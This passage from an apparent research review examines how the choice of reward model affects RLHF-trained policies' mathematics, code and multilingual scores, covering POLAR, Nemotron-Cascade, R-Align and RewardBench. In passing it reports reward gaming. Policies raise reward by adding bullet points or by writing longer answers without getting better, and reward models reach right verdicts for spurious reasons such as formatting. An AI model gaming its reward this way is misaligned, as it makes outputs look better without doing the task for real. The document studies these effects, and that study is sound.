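The policies were four finished chat models: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and InternLM3-8B-Instruct from Shanghai AI Laboratory, where many of the researchers work. As in the experiments of Meng and colleagues, the tax is therefore measured against a chat model rather than an SFT checkpoint.

The conventional reward models differ in size, base model and data. InternLM2-7B and InternLM2-20B were trained on 2.4 million preference pairs, some labelled by people and some by AI. Skywork-8B, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Skywork-27B, built on Google's Gemma-2-27B, were trained on only 80,000 curated pairs. The largest, WorldPM-72B, is built on Qwen2.5-72B. Wang, Lin and colleagues (*WorldPM*, 2025) trained it on 15 million pairs of StackExchange answers, treating the answer with more net votes as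 the preferred one. The version used here was then trained further on UltraFeedback.

The tables below give accuracy in percent, with scores below the starting model's in bold. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with over 12,000 questions. The paper's appendix captions define both Skywork abbreviations as the 8B model, but the averages in the main results show that the second is Skywork-27B, so there are seven different reward models.

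Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Reward model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (start)* | 83.40 | 51.80 | 71.34 | 70.04 | 49.57 |
| InternLM2-7B | **83.02** | **47.40** | **54.27** | **64.20** | **48.11** |
| InternLM2-20B | **83.09** | **45.80** | **59.15** | **57.98** | **47.53** |
| Skywork-8B | 85.06 | **47.40** | **64.63** | 70.43 | 50.14 |
| Skywork-27B | **82.49** | **50.00** | **63.41** | **69.26** | 49.84 |
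| WorldPM-72B | 85.52 | 53.60 | **70.12** | 71.60 | 50.68 |
| POLAR-1.8B | 85.82 | 56.40 | **70.72** | 71.98 | 51.57 |
| POLAR-7B | 88.40 | 56.00 | **70.73** | 73.54 | 52.66 |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Reward model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (start)* | 91.13 | 75.80 | 84.15 | 74.32 | 55.33 |
| InternLM2-7B | **88.70** | **72.00** | **78.66** | **66.93** | **52.30** |
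| InternLM2-20B | **89.84** | **75.40** | **76.83** | **71.28** | **54.89** |
| Skywork-8B | **90.45** | 75.80 | **79.88** | **73.54** | 55.54 |
| Skywork-27B | **91.05** | 76.10 | **81.71** | 74.71 | 55.34 |
| WorldPM-72B | 91.40 | **75.30** | **81.41** | **73.54** | 55.48 |
| POLAR-1.8B | 91.58 | 76.80 | 84.15 | 76.65 | 55.97 |
| POLAR-7B | 92.19 | 77.20 | 87.20 | 75.10 | 56.65 |

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct:

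| Reward model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (start)* | 95.30 | 83.40 | 90.24 | 82.88 | 68.38 |
| InternLM2-7B | **95.00** | **79.40** | **84.15** | **82.10** | **67.56** |
| InternLM2-20B | 95.45 | **83.24** | **89.02** | **82.49** | 69.82 |
| Skywork-8B | 95.38 | **83.20** | 90.24 | **78.60** | 69.88 |
| Skywork-27B | **91.96** | **81.60** | 90.85 | **77.04** | 70.23 |
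| WorldPM-72B | 95.56 | 84.24 | **90.00** | 83.58 | 69.15 |
| POLAR-1.8B | 96.06 | 84.00 | 90.89 | 84.05 | 69.94 |
| POLAR-7B | 95.98 | 84.80 | 91.46 | 86.38 | 70.42 |

InternLM3-8B-Instruct:

| Reward model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (start)* | 90.22 | 76.00 | 81.10 | 67.70 | 57.49 |
| InternLM2-7B | **89.31** | **70.60** | 82.93 | 74.32 | 58.05 |
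| InternLM2-20B | **89.99** | **74.40** | **78.66** | 69.65 | 57.99 |
| Skywork-8B | **89.92** | 76.80 | **78.88** | 70.43 | 57.94 |
| Skywork-27B | 90.45 | 76.00 | **78.66** | 70.04 | 57.96 |
| WorldPM-72B | 90.98 | 77.60 | 81.10 | 73.15 | 58.20 |
| POLAR-1.8B | 91.05 | 77.60 | 82.93 | 73.54 | 60.00 |
| POLAR-7B | 91.96 | 78.40 | 84.15 | 75.10 | 59.98 |

Each reward model has 20 scores across the four tables. InternLM2-7B produced a tax in 17 of them, InternLM2-20B in 16, Skywork-27B in 10, Skywork-8B in 9 and WorldPM in 5. Each POLAR model produced a tax in only one, on HumanEval with Llama, where the difference is a single problem. Many of the other taxes are just as small and may be noise.

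The largest losses on Llama are unlikely to be due to chance. With InternLM2-7B, Llama solved 28 fewer HumanEval problems than before training, a drop of more than three standard errors. HumanEval scores differed by 15.9 points between WorldPM and InternLM2-7B, and MBPP scores differed by 13.6 points between WorldPM and InternLM2-20B. Both gaps are about three standard errors. Luck probably exaggerates them, because they are the largest of many possible comparisons, but they are much stronger evidence that the preference model affects code scores than the differences of one or two problems that Dong and colleagues found.

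Most of the HumanEval scores after training look like single runs, although Dou and colleagues write that they averaged each result over several random seeds, which would be more reliable. Of the 28 scores, 23 correspond to a whole number of solved problems out of 164, and an average of three runs would do that only about a third of the time.

WorldPM's good results are surprising, because StackExchange votes did badly in Ivison and colleagues' experiments. Model size may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes on the votes and tested them on pairs with a known right answer. As training went on, the 1.5B model improved on none of these tests, the 7B model on some, and the 72B model on all. They also compared two 72B reward models trained on the same in-house preferences, only one of which had first been trained on the votes. The policy trained with that model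 scored 64.5 on an in-house coding test and 62.4 on a mathematics test, compared with 56.6 and 60.1 for the other policy. Both tests follow Arena-Hard's method, in which a model judges the answers, so they measure correctness less directly than HumanEval or GSM8K.

### The same reward model on different policies

The next table averages over the five conventional reward models. The second column counts taxes among the 25 scores in each policy's table. The last column is for MMMLU-Lite, a version of MMLU in 15 languages and also one of the 20 benchmarks.

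| Policy | Scores below start | Average change, five tests | Average change, MMMLU-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17 of 25 | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 25 | −1.8 | −9.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14 of 25 | −0.9 | −9.4 |
| InternLM3-8B | 8 of 25 | +0.5 | −2.8 |

On the five main tests, the Qwen policies had a tax about as often as Llama, but it was smaller. This may be partly because they started out stronger. By the calculation used earlier for Dong and colleagues' pipeline, the share of mixed pairs falls from 41% at 71% accuracy to 18% at 90%, which leaves a reward model fewer chances to reward the wrong answer. But starting strength cannot be the whole explanation, because InternLM3 lost less than Qwen2.5-7B on HumanEval and gained on MBPP, even though it started lower on both.

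The order reverses on the multilingual test. Qwen2.5-32B fell from 60.4 to 45.7 with InternLM2-7B and to 54.3 with WorldPM, the best of the five. A developer who checked only GSM8K and HumanEval would have missed the biggest loss. Dou and colleagues do not examine the wrong answers, so it is unclear whether the policies lost knowledge in other languages or stopped giving answers in the expected format.

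A shared base model does not explain the pattern either. Skywork-8B was built from the same model that served as the Llama policy, yet training with it lowered that policy's scores by 6.7 points on HumanEval and 4.4 on MATH-500. The Llama policy scored higher on both benchmarks when trained with WorldPM, which was built on Qwen.

Training strength could account for some of the differences, because Dou and colleagues report a single set of PPO settings for all the reward models. On Llama, WorldPM raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 23.7% to 41.2%, while the other four conventional models raised it to 48.6–51.7%. WorldPM's smaller tax on Llama may therefore come partly from weaker training. On InternLM3, though, WorldPM had the highest AlpacaEval score of the five conventional models, at 70.9%, and no tax on any of the five main tests.

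### How POLAR works

POLAR stands for policy discriminative learning. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Solving that formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. Each reward function thus corresponds to a target policy $\pi^*$, and an answer earns a high reward if the target policy is much more likely to write it than the starting policy is. Dou and colleagues conclude that a reward model could learn to recognize differences between policies first and learn what people like afterwards.

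In the first stage, they took the opening of a text and chose two language models at random from a pool of 184, which included 78 intermediate checkpoints of a single model. One model wrote two continuations, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the other wrote one, $b$. POLAR reads two continuations at a time, and training minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,a_1,a_2)-r(x,a_1,b)\big),$$

so two texts by the same model should score higher together than two texts by different models. This needs no human labels and contains no information about which text is better. The larger version, POLAR-7B, went through 3.6 trillion tokens of such data, which took 912 GPUs about a week.

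The second stage adds human rankings of three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer became the reference, and POLAR learned to score the second-best higher than the worst when comparing each with that reference.

During PPO, the reward for a policy's answer depends on how well it matches a reference answer to the same prompt. In one example from the paper, the prompt is to count the letter r in "strawberry", and the reference is a single sentence giving the answer as 3. POLAR-7B scored an exact copy of the reference at 0.7 and a reworded correct sentence at −1.3. Changing the 3 in the reference to a 2 lowered the score to −9.5, so POLAR does more than count shared words. But a correct answer that first spelled out the letters scored only −6.5, so presentation also affects the score a good deal.

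### References as a confound

The references for PPO came from four stronger models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1. If the reference for a mathematics problem is correct, POLAR can compare the policy's result with it without solving the problem, whereas a conventional reward model has to judge the solution without a reference.

Dou and colleagues ran PPO with the conventional reward models in two ways, once with the usual scoring and once with the reference inserted into the prompt as a "desired output", and published the better result. The usual scoring consistently did better, so the conventional results in the tables come from training without references. The comparison with POLAR is still unequal, because POLAR had been trained almost entirely to use references and the conventional models had never been trained to use them.

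A preference test in the same paper suggests how much a reference can help. The task is to choose the second-best of three answers over the worst, with the best available as a reference. On STEM questions, Skywork-27B was right 54.8% of the time without the reference, and POLAR-7B 81.0% with it. An OpenAI embedding model, which only measures how similar two texts are, reached 72.9% by choosing the answer closer to the reference. The paper's abstract gives 54.8% as the best result of a conventional model, although InternLM2-20B reached 60.7% when given the reference.

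To separate the effects of references and the first stage of POLAR training, Dou and colleagues trained reward models of both sizes on the same human rankings, with and without each. They then used each reward model to train InternLM3-8B-Instruct. The table shows the change in the policy's score, averaged over the two sizes.

| Added to the reward model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | MMLU-Pro |
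|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | −0.3 | +1.9 | +0.6 | +3.1 | +0.9 |
| POLAR's first stage | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.5 | +0.4 | +1.4 |

Across the five tests, references added 1.2 points on average and the first stage added 1.1, so about half of POLAR's advantage over a conventional reward model with the same human data comes from the references. Most of the individual changes are within the noise, and InternLM3 already had the smallest tax of any policy. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether references alone would have prevented Llama's losses on code.

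Good reference answers alone are not enough to raise scores. Dou and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the policies directly on the reference answers, and 13 of the 15 scores on the five tests fell below the starting model's. Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 84.1% to 76.2% on HumanEval, whereas PPO with POLAR-7B and the same references raised it to 87.2%. One would expect this from the contrast Shenfeld and colleagues draw between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

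The pool of 184 models in POLAR's first stage included Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and both Qwen policies, so POLAR had already been trained on text from three of the four policies it later scored. This was another advantage, and the ablation does not separate its effect from that of the rest of the first stage.

The comparison among the five conventional reward models does not have these problems. All five trained the same policies on the same prompts with the same settings, and none used references, so missing references cannot explain why InternLM2-7B caused more damage than WorldPM. The five still differ in size, base model and training data, so the comparison shows that the choice of reward model matters, but not which property made the difference.

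### Preference accuracy and benchmark changes

If weak reasoning in the reward model causes the tax, more accurate reward models should cause a smaller one. *RM-Bench* includes three of the five conventional models. The accuracy columns below give the share of pairs in which each model scored the correct solution higher, averaged over all style combinations. The last two columns give the average change in benchmark scores across the four policies, with GSM8K and MATH-500 as mathematics and HumanEval and MBPP as code.

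| Reward model | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, code | Change, mathematics | Change, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 71.4 | 49.7 | −2.7 | −4.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 66.8 | 56.7 | −1.2 | −4.6 |
| Skywork-8B | 60.6 | 54.5 | −0.4 | −1.9 |
| Skywork-27B | – | – | −0.9 | −2.0 |
| WorldPM-72B | – | – | +0.9 | +0.3 |

In mathematics, ranking the three reward models by accuracy gives exactly the reverse of their ranking by policy results. InternLM2-7B was the most accurate and lowered scores the most, with MATH-500 falling by 3.8 to 5.4 points across all four policies. On code, the most accurate model, InternLM2-20B, also had the worst result, though only narrowly.

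Style bias doesn't support the explanation either. When the wrong mathematics solution had the more elaborate style, InternLM2-7B still chose the right one 67.0% of the time, while Skywork-8B did so only 28.4% of the time. These pairs suggest that Skywork-8B should have been the riskier reward model for mathematics.

The results for the remaining models are harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that WorldPM scores 77.8% on the mathematics pairs and 70.2% on the code pairs. This would fit its small tax, but they adjusted the scores statistically for style, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table. In *RewardBench 2*, Skywork-27B has a slightly higher overall score than Skywork-8B (75.8 against 73.1), yet the policies trained with it did no better in mathematics or code.

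Dou and colleagues' preference test only partly agrees with the benchmarks. Both POLAR models beat InternLM2-20B and Skywork-27B on STEM, and also produced better policies. On code, they beat both only when the conventional models did not see the reference. With it, Skywork-27B scored 68.4%, the same as POLAR-7B and above POLAR-1.8B's 65.8%. The test also cannot rank the two conventional models. Without references, InternLM2-20B scored 52.4% on STEM and 63.2% on code, while Skywork-27B scored 54.8% and 60.5%. These percentages are consistent with sets of only 84 STEM and 76 coding questions, which would make each gap two questions.

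*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) cites three earlier studies in which more accurate reward models did not necessarily lead to stronger policies. In the POLAR comparison, the training prompts may be part of the reason. They came mainly from general collections such as UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, so most rewards went to ordinary chat answers, and few would have depended on a reward model's accuracy on competition mathematics. The reward model's preferences among chat answers affected nearly all the rewards, and could also have changed how the policies write solutions and code.

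## Nemotron-Cascade and R-Align (2025–2026): preference training of reasoning models

Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. Preference training can change the length and style of that working even when the preference model reads only the answer. Two recent studies of small reasoning models found opposite effects. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that preference training raised scores in mathematics, science and code by up to 11 points. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained one policy against six preference models, and 22 of 24 scores on such tests fell. The size of the loss varied with the preference model, but their measure of the preference model's reasoning explains only part of the variation.

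### How preference training reaches the reasoning

NVIDIA's researchers gave their reward model only the final summary from each response, not the chain of reasoning. The training update still changed the probability of every token, including those in the reasoning. Training therefore makes a reasoning habit more common if it tends to come before high-scoring summaries, whether or not it makes the answer more accurate.

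Response length has a more direct effect. The researchers cut off responses at 12,000 tokens during preference training. A response cut off before its reasoning ended had no summary, so the reward model usually gave the unfinished text a low score. This pushes the policy towards shorter reasoning, regardless of how well the reward model judges mathematics. Shorter reasoning lets a model finish more answers within a test's token limit, but it may leave out steps that a hard problem needs.

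GSM8K is too easy to show such effects in these models, so researchers use harder tests. The AIME competition has 30 problems a year. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 of the best questions in GPQA. LiveCodeBench includes the date of each programming problem, so researchers can leave out those published before a model's training cutoff.

### Preference training before mathematics and code

The NVIDIA team fine-tuned Alibaba's pretrained 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on answers largely from DeepSeek's reasoning models. They then ran five stages of reinforcement learning, starting with preference training. That first stage used a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on 82,000 preference pairs. The mathematics and code stages used verifiable rewards.

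The table follows one of the 8B models through all the stages. IFEval checks whether answers obey explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

| After this stage | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench v5 | MMLU | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 83.8 | 71.6 | 64.2 | 59.6 | 83.6 | 71.7 | 66.3 |
| Preference training | 86.4 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 70.3 | 83.9 | 89.9 | 45.5 |
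| Instruction following | 85.6 | 72.3 | 65.2 | 69.0 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 83.3 |
| Mathematics | 90.2 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.7 |
| Code | 88.3 | 81.8 | 67.7 | 74.3 | 84.3 | 85.4 | 83.1 |
| Software repair | 88.8 | 81.4 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 83.7 |

Preference training added 10.7 points on LiveCodeBench for one 8B model, more than the four later stages combined. It added 11.0 points for the other 8B model and 9.1 for the 14B model. AIME scores rose in all six comparisons, by 0.7 to 3.5 points. The only alignment tax was on IFEval, where the three models lost between 13.6 and 20.8 points.

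The training prompts contained no mathematics or competitive programming, so the reward model cannot have produced these gains by ranking right solutions above wrong ones. The researchers had removed such prompts because they considered programs more reliable for checking the answers. In an early run that kept the mathematics prompts, the AIME 2025 score was 2% lower.

Nemotron-Cascade attributes the gains to less verbose and repetitive reasoning. On a later version of LiveCodeBench, preference training sharply reduced reasoning tokens and raised accuracy on easy, medium and hard problems. Small SFT checkpoints also tended to leave 15–20% of AIME answers unfinished at a limit of 32,000 tokens. If finishing within the limit accounts for most of the improvement, a much weaker reward model might have worked nearly as well. A run that rewarded only finishing within the limit would test this.

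### Size and type of reward model

The 3% advantage on AIME 2025 mentioned earlier, for a 72B reward model over a 7B one, comes from a separate *Nemotron-Cascade* experiment with an older 7B policy. With the 7B reward model, the policy increased its reward mainly by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with the 72B model.

Other training choices changed AIME 2025 scores almost as much as the reward model did. In three runs with the 7B reward model, the researchers varied how they averaged the loss and whether they limited extreme rewards. The runs' best checkpoints scored 51.2, 52.6 and 53.2, a range of 2 points.

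They compared types of base model only by the RewardBench scores of the resulting reward models. The best reward model built on Qwen3-14B, which Alibaba had trained for reasoning, scored 91.7, against 93.2 for one built on the older Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A base model that reasons well does not necessarily make a better reward model, at least when it has to give a single score without writing out its analysis.

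### The order of training stages

In the table, instruction-following training, the stage after preference training, erased 2.8 of the 3.5 points gained on AIME 2025 and 2.1 of the 3.1 gained on GPQA. This is an exception to the NVIDIA team's statement that later stages rarely undo earlier gains. The two other models did not lose accuracy on AIME 2025 at that stage. The team links such losses to shorter reasoning. The mathematics stage more than made up for the AIME loss, but GPQA fell again during that stage, to just below its SFT level, before recovering during code training.

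Nemotron-Cascade gives several reasons to expect little forgetting, including the one from *RL's Razor*, that the policy learns from its own answers. Another is that the rewards mostly agree, since less repetition helps in both chat and mathematics. Where rewards conflict, as when a strict word limit rules out the answer people would prefer, a later stage can still undo the gains of an earlier one.

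An earlier version of the recipe put mathematics and code before preference training. The researchers reversed the order after finding that a preference-trained model started the mathematics stage with higher accuracy and needed fewer steps. Swapping preference training and instruction following gave much worse results.

Three months later, in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) put instruction-following training first and moved preference training to a later stage. They used a newer model with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. Preference training with their new generative reward model hardly affected instruction following, whereas instruction-following training could lower chat quality, so they used preference training afterwards to restore it. They also added a small KL penalty to protect other abilities and trained for only about 30 steps,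 compared with 800 in the earlier recipe. They conclude that the best order depends on the model and its training data.

Mathematics scores can also fall without a preference model. Before preference training, Yang and colleagues added a stage in which the policy learned from its own best earlier checkpoints, one for each type of task. The best checkpoint for mathematics was the original SFT model. In a test on mathematics alone, learning from it raised AIME 2025 from 89.9 to 92.0, back to the SFT model's level. The intermediate stages had apparently lowered the score by about 2 points, although their rewards came from automatic checks. Anyone who compared only the SFT checkpoint with the finished model could mistake such a loss for an effect of the preference model.

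### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A generative reward model writes out a comparison of two answers before choosing the better one, but developers usually train and test it only on its final choice. It can then learn to pick the right answer for a bad reason, which Lai and colleagues call spurious correctness.

In their example, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and gives advice in a bulleted list, while the other explains the physiology of anxiety and tells the user to practise more. The generative reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but its stated reason is that bullet points are easier to scan.

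A rule that prefers better-formatted answers can work well on a fixed set of test pairs, because better answers often have better formatting. But during training, the policy can earn a higher reward by adding bullet points without improving anything else. The same could happen in mathematics if a preference model chooses correct solutions because they look tidy.

To measure the problem, Lai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each test pair, given the correct verdict or the comments of human reviewers. Gemini 3 Pro then checked whether the generative reward model's explanation identified the same decisive difference. If $a$ is the share of right verdicts and $s$ is the share of those with a mismatched explanation, the fidelity score is

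$$F = a\,(1-s).$$

Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, for example, gave the right verdict on 74.1% of pairs from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written reasons. For 40.0% of those correct verdicts, its explanation did not match the human reasons, so its fidelity score was 44.5%.

Human annotators largely agreed with Gemini 3 Pro in a check of 53 cases. Still, a mismatch is not always a mistake, since two people can prefer the same answer for different good reasons. Gemini 3 Pro had the fewest mismatches of the models tested, perhaps partly because it wrote the reference explanations.

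Lai and colleagues first compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a published generative reward model. Their label accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other on three tests, but RRM-32B's explanations failed to match far more often (59.0% on HelpSteer3). The reward rose when either model supervised the training of a Qwen3-8B policy, but the policy's average score across chat, science, code and instruction following improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B. The two preference models also differ in size and training, so their explanations may not be the cause of the different scores.

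### Training the explanation as well as the verdict

For a more controlled comparison, Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B as generative reward models in two ways. The ordinary version received a reward of 1 for every right verdict, while the R-Align version received it only if OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B also found that its explanation matched the reference. The preference data included mathematics and code.

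At 14B parameters, verdict-only training raised label accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5% but raised the share of mismatched explanations from 40.0% to 46.9%. R-Align raised label accuracy to 76.3% and cut mismatches to 29.2%.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba's Qwen team report a similar decline, using human reviewers' explanations as the reference. After verdict-only training, their generative reward model recovered 21% of the reviewers' reasons, down from 25%. Rewarding the reasons as well raised the figure to 37%. In the verdict-only model, the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. The team tested the policies trained with the two versions of the reward model only on Arena-Hard v2, so the experiment doesn't measure any alignment tax on mathematics or code.

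### Scores with six preference models

Lai and colleagues then used PPO to train Qwen3-8B, this time as the policy, on prompts from the chatbot comparison site Arena. Another model had written a reference answer for each prompt. The policy earned +1 if the preference model judged its answer better than the reference and −1 otherwise. An answer much longer than the reference also earned −1, but the chain of reasoning did not count towards its length.

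The first two numeric columns give the preference model's results on HelpSteer3, and the rest give the policy's scores. WildBench and Arena-Hard v2 are chat benchmarks.

| Preference model | Label accuracy | Fidelity | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | WildBench | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *None (start)* | – | – | 77.6 | 67.6 | 60.9 | 50.8 | 72.8 | 26.5 |
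| 8B, untrained | 72.9 | 39.5 | 77.7 | 64.8 | 59.7 | 48.8 | 79.4 | 46.6 |
| 8B, verdict only | 72.9 | 40.4 | 73.7 | 58.3 | 58.7 | 47.4 | 84.3 | 53.1 |
| 8B, R-Align | 73.1 | 47.8 | 75.4 | 64.2 | 59.0 | 51.5 | 89.2 | 59.5 |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1 | 44.5 | 76.1 | 64.1 | 59.5 | 50.5 | 83.7 | 51.0 |
| 14B, verdict only | 75.5 | 40.1 | 75.5 | 64.8 | 57.1 | 50.1 | 88.1 | 55.9 |
| 14B, R-Align | 76.3 | 54.0 | 76.5 | 67.2 | 60.3 | 49.4 | 92.6 | 60.2 |

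"Untrained" means that Qwen3 judged the answers without any further training for the task.

Preference models with similar label accuracy produced different scores in mathematics and code. The 8B verdict-only and R-Align models differed by 0.2 points in label accuracy, but the policies trained with them differed by 5.9 points on AIME 2025 and 4.1 on LiveCodeBench. Averaged over the four reasoning tests, the tax was 4.7 points with the verdict-only model and 1.7 with R-Align. At 14B, the tax was 2.4 points with the verdict-only model and 0.9 with R-Align, although the policy trained with the verdict-only model scored higher on LiveCodeBench.

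The 8B untrained and verdict-only models had the same label accuracy on HelpSteer3 and almost the same fidelity score, yet their AIME 2025 results differed by 6.5 points. Fidelity on this test therefore cannot explain that gap, which is the largest in the table. At 8B, R-Align also did no better on the reasoning tests than using the untrained model, whose average tax was 1.5 points, though it was clearly better in chat.

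Lai and colleagues report that fidelity on HelpSteer3 has a correlation of 0.95 with the policy's average score on all eight benchmarks, compared with 0.37 for label accuracy. Much of this contrast depends on RRM-32B, which caused the collapse and is also included in the calculation. Among the six preference models in the table, the correlations are 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for label accuracy. For the average of the four reasoning tests alone, they are 0.56 and 0.44, a difference that means little with only six policies.

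The starting checkpoint may explain why NVIDIA's models improved and Qwen3-8B mostly got worse. NVIDIA started from SFT checkpoints that still wrote too much, whereas Qwen3-8B had already gone through Alibaba's post-training. Zhang and colleagues saw the same contrast on GSM8K, where iterative DPO helped an SFT checkpoint and hurt a finished chat model. NVIDIA also used a much larger reward model and kept mathematics out of the prompts, so comparing the two studies cannot isolate the cause.

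### Thirty questions a year

One AIME question is worth 3.3 points on a single attempt, and a reasoning model may solve a problem once and fail it the next time. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in single-run scores for nine models, each tested with 20 random seeds. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) therefore treats a 3-point gain from a single run as usually noise.

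Averaging several attempts per question reduces this problem. NVIDIA's researchers averaged 64 attempts on AIME and 8 on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. According to *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score is 1.8 points with 16 attempts per question, 1.2 with 32 and 0.7 with 64. The difference between two 64-attempt scores therefore has a standard error of about $0.7\sqrt{2}\approx 1.0$ point. The 8B models' AIME gains of 2.2 to 3.5 points after preference training are probably more than sampling noise, but the 14B model's gains of 0.7 and 1.5 points are less certain.

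Lai and colleagues do not state how many attempts they averaged. It cannot have been 1, 4, 8 or 16, because the starting score on AIME 2024 is 77.6, and 16 attempts at 30 questions could give 77.5 or 77.7 but nothing in between. If they used 32, the standard error of a difference would be about 1.7 points. The 5.9-point gap between the two trained 8B preference models on AIME 2025 would then be 3.5 standard errors, and the 2.4-point gap at 14B would be 1.4.

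More attempts at the same 30 questions do not remove the effect of chance in which questions the competition set. If the difference between two policies' success rates varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 15 points, the choice of questions would add a standard error of $15/\sqrt{30}\approx 2.7$ points, and the 5.9-point gap would be only about two standard errors. The same two policies were 1.7 points apart on the 2024 questions.

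Results also vary between training runs, and the table has only one policy for each preference model. In NVIDIA's experiments with the 7B reward model, changing only the training settings moved the AIME 2025 score by 2.0 points, nearly as much as the 2.4-point gap between the verdict-only and R-Align models at 14B.

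## RewardBench 2 (2025): whether reward-model tests predict benchmark scores

Checking for an alignment tax with a full training run is expensive, so developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a test. *RewardBench 2* examined how well such scores predict later results. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between test scores and best-of-N results was 0.87. For PPO, low test scores identified the deliberately spoiled reward models, but among the other 14, higher scores went with worse policies. One reason may be that a reward model can pass some tests by recognizing a style. Another is that accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores of good and bad answers are.

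### Style in the original test

*RewardBench* measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Its reasoning set contains 984 code pairs, covering 164 problems in each of six programming languages, and 447 mathematics pairs. The overall reasoning score weights the two subjects equally. The working and buggy programs in a code pair often differ by only one or two tokens, so style does little to distinguish them. Each mathematics pair contains a reference solution to a MATH problem, which the paper describes as a human answer, and a wrong solution by a fine-tuned GPT-4.

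A reward model could therefore pass the mathematics pairs by recognizing each answer's author, and the scores of individual models suggest that this happens. The code column is the average over the six languages.

| Preference model | Mathematics pairs | Code pairs |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 98.7 | 96.0 |
| OpenAssistant, 1.4B parameters | 95.1 | 60.0 |
| FsfairX | 77.9 | 95.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 67.3 | 98.1 |
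| UltraRM-13B | 45.4 | 79.5 |
| PairRM | 33.3 | 64.6 |
| Beaver-7B | 8.7 | 60.5 |

The small OpenAssistant model beat GPT-4 Turbo by 28 points in mathematics but was not far above chance on code, so its mathematics score probably did not come from checking the algebra. Beaver-7B's score of 8.7% is even stronger evidence that style affects the results. A reward model with no mathematical ability and no preference for either style would score about 50%, with a standard error of 2.4 points. Beaver-7B therefore separated the two kinds of solution almost every time but preferred the wrong kind. A model with the opposite preference would score 91.3% with no more mathematical ability. The researchers acknowledge that the format of the reasoning pairs might include "spurious correlations".

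The split by subject also complicates the comparison by Dong and colleagues. UltraRM-13B scored 62.4 on reasoning overall but below chance on mathematics. At that mathematics score, wrong labels would outnumber right ones by 9 per 100. Yet the policy trained with it gained 4.7 points on GSM8K. Either UltraRM-13B ranked the policy's own solutions more accurately than it ranked these pairs, or the gain had little to do with how well it identified correct solutions.

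### Two answers from the same model

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) paired right and wrong answers written by the same language model, so the answers in a pair did not differ in authorship. The problems came from five benchmarks with checkable answers, including MATH and MBPP-Plus. For each problem, one of four language models wrote 32 answers, and the benchmark's own checker marked them right or wrong. The researchers then drew five pairs per problem.

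They also tested nine of the reward models by training with them. They used each one to label Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to the same 8,000 prompts, then trained Llama on the resulting pairs with DPO. The ratings in the last column come from 12,190 votes that Chatbot Arena visitors cast on the models' answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a rating of 1178 without the extra training.

| Reward model | MATH pairs | MBPP-Plus pairs | Rating after DPO |
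|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-70B | 79 | 68 | 1216 |
| Athene-8B | 71 | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 73 | 44 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 68 | 74 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 71 | 54 | 1189 |
| Skywork-8B | 70 | 52 | 1176 |
| Skywork-27B | 63 | 59 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 70 | 58 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-340B | 65 | 49 | 1172 |
| *Naive verbosity baseline* | 50 | 31 | – |

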